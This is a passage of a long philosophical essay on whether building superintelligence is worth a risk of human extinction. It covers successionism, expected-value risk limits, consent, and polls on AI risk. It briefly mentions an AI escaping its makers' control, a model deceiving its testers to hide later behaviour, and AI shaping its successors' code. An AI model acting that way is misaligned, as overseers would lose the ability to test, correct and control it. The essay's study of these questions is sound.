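Thinking that a conscious machine's pain matters less because the machine is made of silicon would be prejudice. But a person can give every being's suffering equal weight and still want their own kind to continue. Parents who love their own children more than their neighbours' do not think the neighbours' children are inferior, and they would refuse to exchange their child for a happier one. The LessWrong discussion *Alignment and succession* describes an artificial forest with glowing mushrooms, trees that are easy to climb, and wolves and bears that never attack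 people. Someone could think that forest was wonderful without wanting it to replace every natural one.

Loyalty to humanity can justify declining to create a successor, since nobody suffers by never existing, but it would not justify exterminating conscious machines that already existed or keeping them in misery.

Vox replies to the successionists that nothing is valuable from a cosmic point of view, because value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to anyone who appeals to the universe's point of view. It is a weaker answer to Shiller, because the artificial beings Shiller describes would also be valuable to themselves.

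Another objection to loyalty is that humanity as it is now cannot be preserved, because over a million years humans will change beyond recognition, die out or give way to something else. Forethought adds that human values will change dramatically over long periods, so an AI future that seemed alien to us would not be unusual in that respect.

However, how something changes can matter as much as how far it changes. Latin slowly turned into Italian without any generation losing the ability to talk to its children, while other languages disappeared because conquerors killed their speakers. *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts the gradual evolution of chimp-like ancestors into humans with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat until the llamas grow clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. People can reasonably care which kind of change happens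 to them, even if their successors would be very good.

The same essay makes one exception, in that it would support trying to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. This argument does depend on hopelessness. Someone loyal to humanity may accept a successor as second best, but only when humanity has no good chance of surviving.

### The public debate in 2026

In September 2025, Faggella organised the gathering that Vox described in May 2026, an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and Vox concluded that successionism is no longer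 a fringe view. Because Faggella invited the guests, the symposium is poor evidence of how common the view is, but it does show that some people who build AI take it seriously.

Some guests hoped to enhance humans or merge them with machines, and others would have been content with no humans at all. Vox also links the movement to effective accelerationism, whose founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, believes that the universe tends to produce ever more intelligent systems and that people should help it do so. But evolution also tends to produce parasites, and doctors do not feel obliged to help them, so a natural tendency is not enough to show what people should do.

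Musk seemed to move closer to Page's side in October 2026. He had long warned that humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk now suggested that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety. He could believe this without wanting humanity replaced, since humans might travel with the machines or stay safely at home.

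In November, several company leaders argued over the less drastic question of whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He has said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

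None of these leaders defended human extinction, or even AI government, but they run companies that depend on public goodwill, so their statements may not reveal everything they think. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern people, which he opposes, and letting it do particular tasks, which he often favours. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because an AI given the task of writing its successors' code may also influence what they are like. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code by September and was speeding up work on the next model. Amodei warned that AI's ability to improve itself may need limits. Power could pass to machines through many convenient decisions of this kind, as Sutton predicts in his fourth step, without anyone choosing succession.

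### How a successor changes the acceptable risk

The value of an AI future without humans can be added to the expected-value rule for accepting a risk of extinction. As before, let *V*₀ be the value of the future without superintelligence, *V*₁ the value of a successful future with it and *p* the probability that building it causes extinction. Let *W* be the value of what the AI does after killing everyone, which the earlier rule set at zero. Building now then has a higher expected value than never building when

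(1 − *p*)*V*₁ + *pW* > *V*₀.

If *W* is lower than *V*₀, and *V*₀ is lower than *V*₁, this means that

*p* < (*V*₁ − *V*₀)/(*V*₁ − *W*).

The table gives the highest acceptable risk when a successful future is worth 100. A negative *W* means the AI future contains more suffering than happiness.

| Value of the future without superintelligence | *W* = −100 | *W* = 0 | *W* = 50 | *W* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
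| 90 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 50 | 25% | 50% | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | Any risk | Any risk |

These limits leave out the deaths of people now alive and any wrong in causing them, so they are far too high for anyone who cares about either. In the bottom row, where humanity's prospects are poor, even a mediocre successor would justify any risk, while in the top row the successor would have to be worth more than 90. Shiller and Faggella can defend replacement without calling humanity's prospects hopeless only because they imagine a successor better than we are. An AI that has escaped its makers' control is unlikely to be the successor they imagine.

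The case for taking a large risk weakens again if people can wait. In Binder's model of when to deploy superintelligence, counting the value of the AI future divides the usual limit by *W*/*V*₁ subtracted from 1:

*p* = λ/(λ + δ) ÷ (1 − *W*/*V*₁).

In his main example, the background hazard (λ) is 0.1% a year and the transition risk falls by 10% a year (δ), which puts the limit at about 1%. The limit rises only to about 2% if an accidental successor would be worth half as much as a successful future, and to 10% if it would be worth nine-tenths as much. Even a fairly optimistic successionist should therefore want to wait for a better successor when safety research is making good progress.

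Someone who wants a successor only because humanity seems doomed has a further reason for patience. They do not need the successor until humanity ends, which might be thousands of years from now. A sudden disaster could leave no time to build one, so there is some case for preparing early, but an AI meant to outlive humanity does not have to replace it.

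## Moral arguments about risking everyone's life

A gamble with the higher expected value can still be wrong if the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. Premise 3, that a real risk of extinction is acceptable when the alternative is hopeless, therefore needs a moral argument as well as a calculation. Its defenders have to explain why poor prospects for humanity would entitle anyone to risk people's lives.

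### Going extinct and being extinct

Philosophers distinguish two things that could make extinction bad. The first is the process of going extinct, in which people suffer, die early and cannot carry out the plans they were living for. The second is the state that follows, with no later generations and nobody to continue human science, art or friendship.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth may stay habitable for a billion more.

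Parfit's ranking depends on the survivors having a long future. With today's population, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and total war kills another 80 million. If preventing a life is as bad as cutting one short, killing the last 1% is worse than killing the first 99% only if the last 1% would have had more than 7.84 billion descendants. If their population stayed at 80 million, with about a million births a year, that would take nearly 8,000 years. Someone who expects humanity to end within a few centuries could therefore reject Parfit's ranking, unless the population recovered quickly.

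If humanity will die out soon anyway, far fewer future lives are at stake, but this does much less to reduce the harm to people now alive. Häggström considers an AI product with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, or about 10 billion if we include the 10¹⁶ future people in one of Bostrom's more cautious estimates. If humanity would die out within a century anyway, only about 13 billion future births are at stake, and the toll including them is about 21,000. That is almost 500,000 times smaller than 10 billion, but the toll would still be 8,000 even if no one else were ever born.

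Häggström is wary of calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. He has also come to see the far future as an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI, which he thinks could kill everyone now alive within a few years.

An AI accident that killed everyone would do much less harm to people alive today only if humanity were going to end very soon anyway. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone next year, an AI accident today would take at most a year of life from each person, instead of about 40 years on average. None of the forecasts of background risk describes anything like this.

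### Whether people who never exist can be wronged

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

Finneron-Burns judges these reasons by contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist cannot reject anything, so she accepts only the last two reasons. By this standard, if everyone freely chose not to have children and this caused no distress, nobody would be wronged, but releasing a plague on purpose would wrong everyone it killed.

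Her conclusion removes the loss of a vast future as an objection to the gamble, which may seem to favor gambling, but it also makes pessimism about that future irrelevant. If the loss of later generations was never an objection, showing that there would be few of them does not weaken the objections that remain.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that merely possible people have no claims on us. Parfit's later work offers one way to defend such claims. Existence might be good for a person without being better for them than never existing, since there would have been nobody to be worse off. If possible people do have claims, a long future adds far more objections to extinction than a short one, though living people's claims are the same either way.

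The length of the future may also be a poor measure of its value. In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia. Adding up happiness therefore doesn't explain why losing the utopia would be terrible and losing the dystopia would not. If what people do and achieve matters in its own right, dying out even a few centuries sooner could be a great loss, because people might have used that time to end extreme poverty or settle the deepest questions in physics.

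### The patient and the passengers

Häggström offers a less favourable comparison than Bostrom's heart surgery. He asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with their two closest family members as a bridge starts to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

A 1% risk of death takes nearly five months off the expected life of a passenger with 40 years left, and nobody sensible would accept that to save five minutes. The heart patient might gain many years, so the taxi story does not show that gambling on a much longer life is wrong. Häggström accepts that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but adds that far more lives are also at stake. His comparison is stronger on consent, because the driver asks permission, while the head of an AI company asks almost none of the eight billion people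 at risk.

Suppose we combine the two stories, so that all the passengers have a fatal disease and the only hospital is across the bridge. Jumping might now be reasonable, and the driver has a good reason to suggest it. But some passengers may have weeks to live and others decades, and some may prefer to wait for the bridge to close. Their illness affects what they might reasonably choose, but it doesn't entitle the driver to make the decision for them.

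As an exception to the requirement for consent, doctors may operate on an unconscious patient if delay would be fatal and they have no reason to think the patient would refuse. An asteroid due next week might create a similar emergency for the whole world. Ageing does not, because most people are conscious, able to give or refuse consent, and likely to live for decades.

In Bostrom's analogy, the patient has months to live, and the disease stands mainly for the ageing and death of individuals. A forecast that humanity will die out in 500 years is different because it doesn't predict the death of anyone now alive. It gives people no personal reason to risk building AI, although they may want to protect their descendants.

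A commenter on Bostrom's post objected that the surgery analogy ignores the patient's preferences and lets a social planner choose. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide. That is a fair defence of the research, but it means his results cannot show whether a company or government may act on them. Other readers pointed out that many people find biological immortality repellent. Such people might refuse the operation even if it were perfectly safe.

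The people who decide whether to build AI may also have different interests from the people who bear the risk. Bostrom mentions that some may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence. Whoever builds it first could become one of the most powerful people in history, and the people at risk would want to know that.

### Collective consent

Scientists have taken a risk on everyone's behalf before. Häggström recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though their 1946 report still called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge had gone ahead with the test in July 1945 without knowing, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

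Häggström does not think the rules of medical consent can simply be extended to AI. If everyone had a veto, one person could block almost any large project, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. Without vetoes, some people will bear risks they never accepted. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

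Häggström's alternative is collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he saw no sign of this. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He says Bostrom's failure to mention consent suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". The criticism seems too harsh, since Bostrom distinguishes between studying a choice and making it, but the omission matters if anyone uses the paper to justify building superintelligence.

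Consent from a majority of the world's people may be necessary to justify risking extinction, but not enough. If 60% agreed, the other 3.2 billion people would face a risk they had not accepted. About two billion people are children, who usually cannot consent even to their own surgery. Democracies do impose some risks on minorities, for example when they approve a chemical plant, but people who are outvoted can go to court, claim compensation or vote for a different government later, which nobody could do after extinction.

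Consent also has to be informed, but voters would have to agree to a risk whose size even experts cannot measure. A surgeon can quote a death rate from thousands of earlier operations, but there are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate one. AI companies test their models before release, but Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation. A model that can deceive its testers could also hide what it would do later.

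### Taking the same risk repeatedly

Häggström warns against applying a limit such as Aaronson's 2% to each new model separately. If each release independently has a 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ:

| Releases | Chance that humanity survives | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 20 | 67% | 33% |
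| 35 | 49% | 51% |
| 50 | 36% | 64% |

If each AI release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. Several companies each releasing a few models a year could reach that number quickly. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, they would have to limit the risk from each release to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

Aaronson's own figure was for AI development as a whole, so this does not count against it. The risks from separate releases also may not be independent. If the main uncertainty is whether a particular safety method works, each harmless release is some evidence that it does, and the total risk rises more slowly than in the table. But later models are more capable, so a method that worked on earlier ones might fail.

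Permission has to cover the whole series of releases for the same reason. People who agree to one release at a 2% risk have not agreed to the 51% combined risk of 35 releases, even if they approve each one separately without seeing the total.

### Decker and everyday risks

Decker doubts that a lack of consent is a special objection to AI. People endanger others whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu, and he suggests that someone who plays outside might even catch a disease that eventually causes human extinction. He thinks that people who base ethics on duties can hardly accept these risks and forbid AI without hypocrisy. If they reply that the risk from AI is larger, he regards this argument about numbers as conceding that consequences decide what is right.

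But duties can have numerical limits, as speed limits show. Someone can believe in a duty not to race through a village without believing that only consequences matter. Drivers also impose similar risks on one another, nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and the law requires licences and insurance. Häggström agrees that nobody can avoid all risk to others. He would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance of catastrophe, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of causing one by crossing the street.

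Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, about as many as road crashes would cause in 130 years.

Decker's other argument is that death is like dreamless sleep, and that once we are dead, it is a matter of "complete indifference" to us. If that means death does not harm the person who dies, a painless extinction would be much less bad than most people think. But AI would then do little good by preventing deaths from cancer or old age, which is his main reason for building it. If more years of life are valuable enough to justify the gamble, losing them must be a serious harm when the gamble fails. A commenter on Decker's post similarly says that if the interests of people now alive are the standard, making them die sooner is "a really big deal".

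Decker also believes that living people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects the average person to dismiss this trade as absurd, even at a risk of 1%. If Decker is right, asking people first would barely weaken his argument and would answer the strongest objection to it. But building AI for people's own good would be paternalism on an extraordinary scale if Häggström is right.

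### The people who would die waiting

The demand for consent can also be used against those who want to stop AI. Bostrom argues that humanity has no risk-free option. Most people who would die without superintelligence did not choose to forgo it. A cancer patient who would gladly take the risk has no more control over a worldwide ban than a healthy person has over a launch. If each person had a veto, one healthy person could deny treatment to everyone who is dying.

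This is a good reason to count the people who would die waiting and to ask for their views, but it does not make launching and refusing morally equal. Most people think the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue, which is why a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to give organs to five patients. An ambulance driver may put pedestrians at small risk to save a life, but may not take a one in ten chance of killing everyone in the city. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, reject the distinction between killing and letting die, so they may find Bostrom's reply decisive.

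Dying patients can sometimes volunteer for an experimental drug because the danger falls mainly on them, but nobody knows how to confine the danger of superintelligence to volunteers.

Averages can also hide how unevenly a gamble's benefits and harms are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom in his model could instead stand for the expected fraction of people who die. One reader noticed that killing 97% of people to give the other 3% another 1,400 years each would then count as an improvement under his simplest model, because the average remaining life would be 42 years, compared with 40 without AI. If the survivors were chosen at random, everyone would have the same 3% chance of a long life as in an all-or-nothing gamble with a 97% risk of extinction.

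Most people would call the lottery monstrous, but the all-or-nothing gamble is worse for anyone who cares about later generations, because the lottery leaves 240 million survivors. Bostrom can reply that he never offered his simplest model as a moral verdict, and that under a version that gives less value to each added year, neither gamble would be worth taking at these odds.

Another comment under his post objects that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Suppose each generation could try an elixir with a 1% chance of killing everyone and a one in a thousand chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Trying it would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 41. If up to a hundred generations in a row had tried it, stopping once it worked, humanity would have had about a 61% chance of dying out and a 6% chance of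 success. Someone who counts only the interests of people alive at the time would have no objection to any of these attempts. Many people will see that as a reason to reject the view.

### Doubts about whether human life is good

Some philosophers question whether extinction would be bad at all. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He concludes that it would be better if there were no more people. Roger Crisp suggests that some suffering, such as the worst torture, may be so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. If so, we cannot be confident that continuing life is good overall.

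These doubts about the value of human life would remain even if humanity were sure to last a billion years. A longer future might strengthen them, because it would contain more suffering. They are also poor reasons to build superintelligence in the hope of longer lives or a larger civilisation, since Benatar would regard creating trillions of new people as trillions of harms. He accepts extinction only if it results from people choosing not to have children, and does not support killing people to cause it.

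### Which moral views accept the gamble

Suppose the factual premises are all true: humanity will die out without superintelligence, success in building it would bring a much better future, and waiting would not make the attempt any safer. A utilitarian who counts all possible lives should then accept a large risk of extinction, because failure would destroy little that would not be lost anyway. For this utilitarian, consent would matter only through its effects, such as the anger or conflict that ignoring it might cause.

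A utilitarian who counts only people alive today should also accept the gamble if it raises their expected well-being, and it could do so even if premise 1 were false.

Contractualists compare individual objections instead of adding up benefits. A dying man has a strong objection to banning risky AI, and a healthy young woman has a strong objection to launching it. If an asteroid will kill her next year anyway, her objection becomes much weaker, and perhaps nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the launch. If humanity will end in several centuries, her objection stays strong because she has just as much life to lose. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's chances beforehand or by what happens to them. A gamble that improves everyone's chances may be easier to justify on the first approach than on the second, which considers the objections of the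 people it kills.

Some moral views give each person a right not to be put in grave danger without agreeing to it. On these views, the argument fails even if all its factual premises are true. Hopelessness may give people an excellent reason to agree to the risk, but they would still have to agree. Some defenders of such rights make an exception when respecting them would lead to disaster. They might allow a desperate attempt to save people who would otherwise all die within months. Certain extinction in the year 3000 would be a much weaker reason for an exception, because nobody now at risk would live to see it without AI.

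## What people say they would accept

If risking everyone's life requires collective consent, public opinion of the gamble matters. Psychologists have asked members of the public how bad human extinction would be, and pollsters have asked whether anyone should build superintelligence. These surveys can help show whether people agree with premise 3's implication that a risk of extinction is more acceptable when humanity's prospects are poor. They cannot show that the gamble is right, because a majority can be wrong about ethics.

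### How bad extinction seems

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) based an experiment on Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars. They recruited 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying. The second difference involves only a quarter as many deaths as the first, so anyone who judged it greater must have been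 thinking of more than the number of victims. Schubert and colleagues call this judging extinction to be "uniquely bad".

Each participant saw one version of the outcomes. Some read about zebras dying instead of people, or about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. Others read a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and have a long future. In the most hopeful version, humanity would go on to a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness, unless everyone died. The table gives the share who judged extinction uniquely bad:

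| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and overlook the long term. The sterility result is weaker evidence for this in the United States, where the increase could have been due to chance. In both countries, promising a very good future raised the share by about 27 percentage points more than the reminder did. Part of that difference may be because this version also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

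Nobody in the experiment read about a miserable future, but if a better future makes extinction seem worse, a bleak one should make it seem less bad. A smaller survey of 183 Americans fits this. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they judged extinction. The correlation was 0.51, so expectations statistically account for about a quarter of the variation in judgements. Those expectations may not cause the judgements, though, since people who are fond of humanity may both dread its end and expect good things of it.

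This gives premise 3 some support as a description of how people think. Someone who expects little of the future probably sees less to lose. But in the basic version, about four-fifths of participants from the general public thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. Despair about later centuries gives them no reason to mind those deaths less.

### Whether pessimists stop caring

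People who expect disaster may still support efforts to prevent it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 US adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly a third of respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers assigned each person one kind of global risk to consider, such as nuclear war, pandemics or technological dangers including unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near saw their assigned risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

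These people do not seem resigned, but their willingness to take extreme measures could lead them to support either a ban on superintelligence or building it in a desperate attempt to save humanity. Billet and colleagues did not ask about rescue attempts that were themselves dangerous.

People who expected God to bring about the end of the world were also less willing to support extreme measures. Those who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, but they also supported extreme measures more strongly, which puzzled the researchers. This group may be the closest counterpart to successionists, though many of them were expecting a religious transformation.

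Despair can also turn people towards private life. The University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity* describes an older international survey in which 48% agreed that "the world's future looks grim" and that people therefore have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The statement combines a forecast with advice, so it is hard to tell how many people accepted both.

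Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found little sign of complete fatalism in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Of 185 Americans, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Coleman and colleagues suggest that some people may still think extinction is inevitable and see little point in delaying it, but they did not test this.

Researchers surveyed two US samples and one Chinese sample. About two-thirds of participants said it would be bad if humanity died out within a century. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The researchers did not mention machines that might take humanity's place, so these figures do not measure support for successionism.

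### How much risk people would tolerate

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority for governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. The median estimates of the actual likelihood were far lower, at 5% and 15%.

These thresholds don't show how much risk people would accept. A person can think that healthcare deserves more attention than a 5% risk of extinction and still refuse to let a company add another 5%. People often object more strongly to a danger that someone creates than to one that already exists.

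The thresholds also change easily. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among the others. Yet the two groups gave extinction about the same priority as each other when they weighed it against issues such as education and homelessness.

In another experiment, 568 Americans estimated the chance of extinction this century. Some first took a short lesson in expected value, which taught them to estimate and weigh risks such as a volcanic eruption. Their median estimate was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not taken the lesson. Like the forecasters' question about odds and percentages, these experiments suggest that people have no settled number in mind. If a poll found that the public would accept a 2% risk of extinction, a slightly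 different poll might well find 0.2% or 10%.

### Polls about building superintelligence

Most pollsters have asked about speed, safety and bans rather than asking for numbers. In February, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

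The most relevant poll is the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from October 2025. In it, 64% of 2,000 US adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in the result. According to the full report (Future of Life Institute, 2025), most people expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway, but nearly three-quarters still favoured slow, heavily regulated development.

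The pollsters did not ask what chance of extinction would count as "proven safe". The phrase suggests almost no risk, but people also call cars and aeroplanes safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a public statement that does not specify an acceptable risk either. Its signatories want a ban that would end only when most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the public firmly supports building it. Transformer also reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

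Voters gave seemingly conflicting answers about bans in two polls from 2026, but the same person could give both. In June, the AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that most supported measures for deploying AI safely rather than an outright ban or a hands-off approach. In September, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence completely. Someone who prefers careful deployment may still say yes to a ban when asked only about that, and may want to ban superintelligence but keep ordinary AI.

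Support for AI in general is also little evidence of whether people would risk extinction to build it. In a US survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong "regardless of the potential benefits". A person who wants AI to read medical scans could give that answer without accepting any risk of extinction. About 66% agreed that AI would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", which is a hope about what humans may achieve. None of these pollsters asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

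People can also take the danger seriously without making it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates this result, because voters who can name only two issues may choose rent and healthcare and still care about AI. Others may leave AI out because they think their vote cannot affect it, which also doesn't mean they accept the risk.

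### What AI researchers have said

In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents were asked how likely extinction was, but not how likely it could be before building AI became wrong. A researcher who gave a 5% chance of disaster and kept working does not necessarily find that risk acceptable. They may think that their own work adds nothing to the danger, or that it makes AI safer.

Some participants also disliked the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in the survey because of its speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know what most AI researchers believe. A vague question can show that researchers are worried, but two people who answer 5% may be imagining very different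 systems, so we learn little from their answers about which system either would agree to build.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. Either way, a poll asking researchers what risk they would accept would need to explain the danger first.

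### Reasons given on a podcast

Polls seldom record the reasons for people's views. Koçak and colleagues tried to identify such reasons in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. According to an earlier version of their study, two language models separately summarised each guest's views on AI, identified the conclusions and listed the premises behind them. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and moral judgements, and added any unstated premises the argument needed. A third model then chose one of the two analyses or combined them.

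The models next paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a conflict that did not depend on any other. LeCun and Yampolskiy's root disagreement was over whether good design can keep AI under control.

The revised version of September 2026 contains 101 optimistic chains of reasoning about extinction. Only six of these, from five speakers, involve the hope that AI will protect humanity, and four, from four speakers, involve the hope that machines will carry on life even if humans die. AI becomes humanity's successor in seven of the 115 pessimistic chains, from six speakers.

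Other reasons for optimism were more common. In ten chains, speakers denied that there is any credible path to superintelligence soon, and in eight they said the danger comes from human misuse rather than from AI acting on its own. In most of the optimistic chains, speakers denied that the danger is serious or close, which is different from arguing that it is worth accepting. Even the speakers who saw AI as a protector mostly argued that it is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it.

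One speaker came closer to welcoming extinction by AI, but only in comparison with a biological catastrophe. The speaker thought AI would probably kill humans for some higher purpose and go on to do something interesting, whereas a biological catastrophe would kill everything on Earth and leave too little time for anything more meaningful to evolve. The speaker did not claim that either was worth risking.

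The study is weaker evidence about values than about forecasts. Guests left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. For Yampolskiy, the models supplied the premise that the destruction of humanity would be bad. If a guest privately disagreed with such a premise, the results might not show it. The share of root disagreements that were about values also rose from 1.2% to 11% between the earlier and revised versions, after the researchers changed the analysis and more than doubled the number of conclusions about extinction.

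### The question that would test premise 3

None of these researchers or pollsters asked people to weigh a risk from AI against a hopeless alternative. A suitable question might read:

> Suppose that without superintelligent AI, humanity will die out in 500 years. If people build it now, there is a 10% chance that it will kill everyone within a few years. If it does not, it will protect humanity for a million years. Should people build it now, spend 30 years making it safer first, or never build it?

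Researchers could vary the question between groups, changing how long humanity has left (50 years or a million), the risk from AI (0.1%, 1% or 50%), and whether success would bring a protector, a conscious successor, or much longer lives for people now alive but no extra safety for the species. Some groups should see the risk as a percentage and others as odds, to check whether the format changes the answer.

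If premise 3 describes how people think, support for building superintelligence at some point should be higher when humanity has 500 years left than when it has a million. If support rises only when humanity has 50 years left, people are probably thinking of their own lives and their children's. If support hardly changes, many of them may believe that nobody is entitled to take such a risk, which the researchers could check by asking them directly.

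The species can wait the 30 years in this example, so the option to wait would help separate people who want to save it from people who hope to live to see the benefits.
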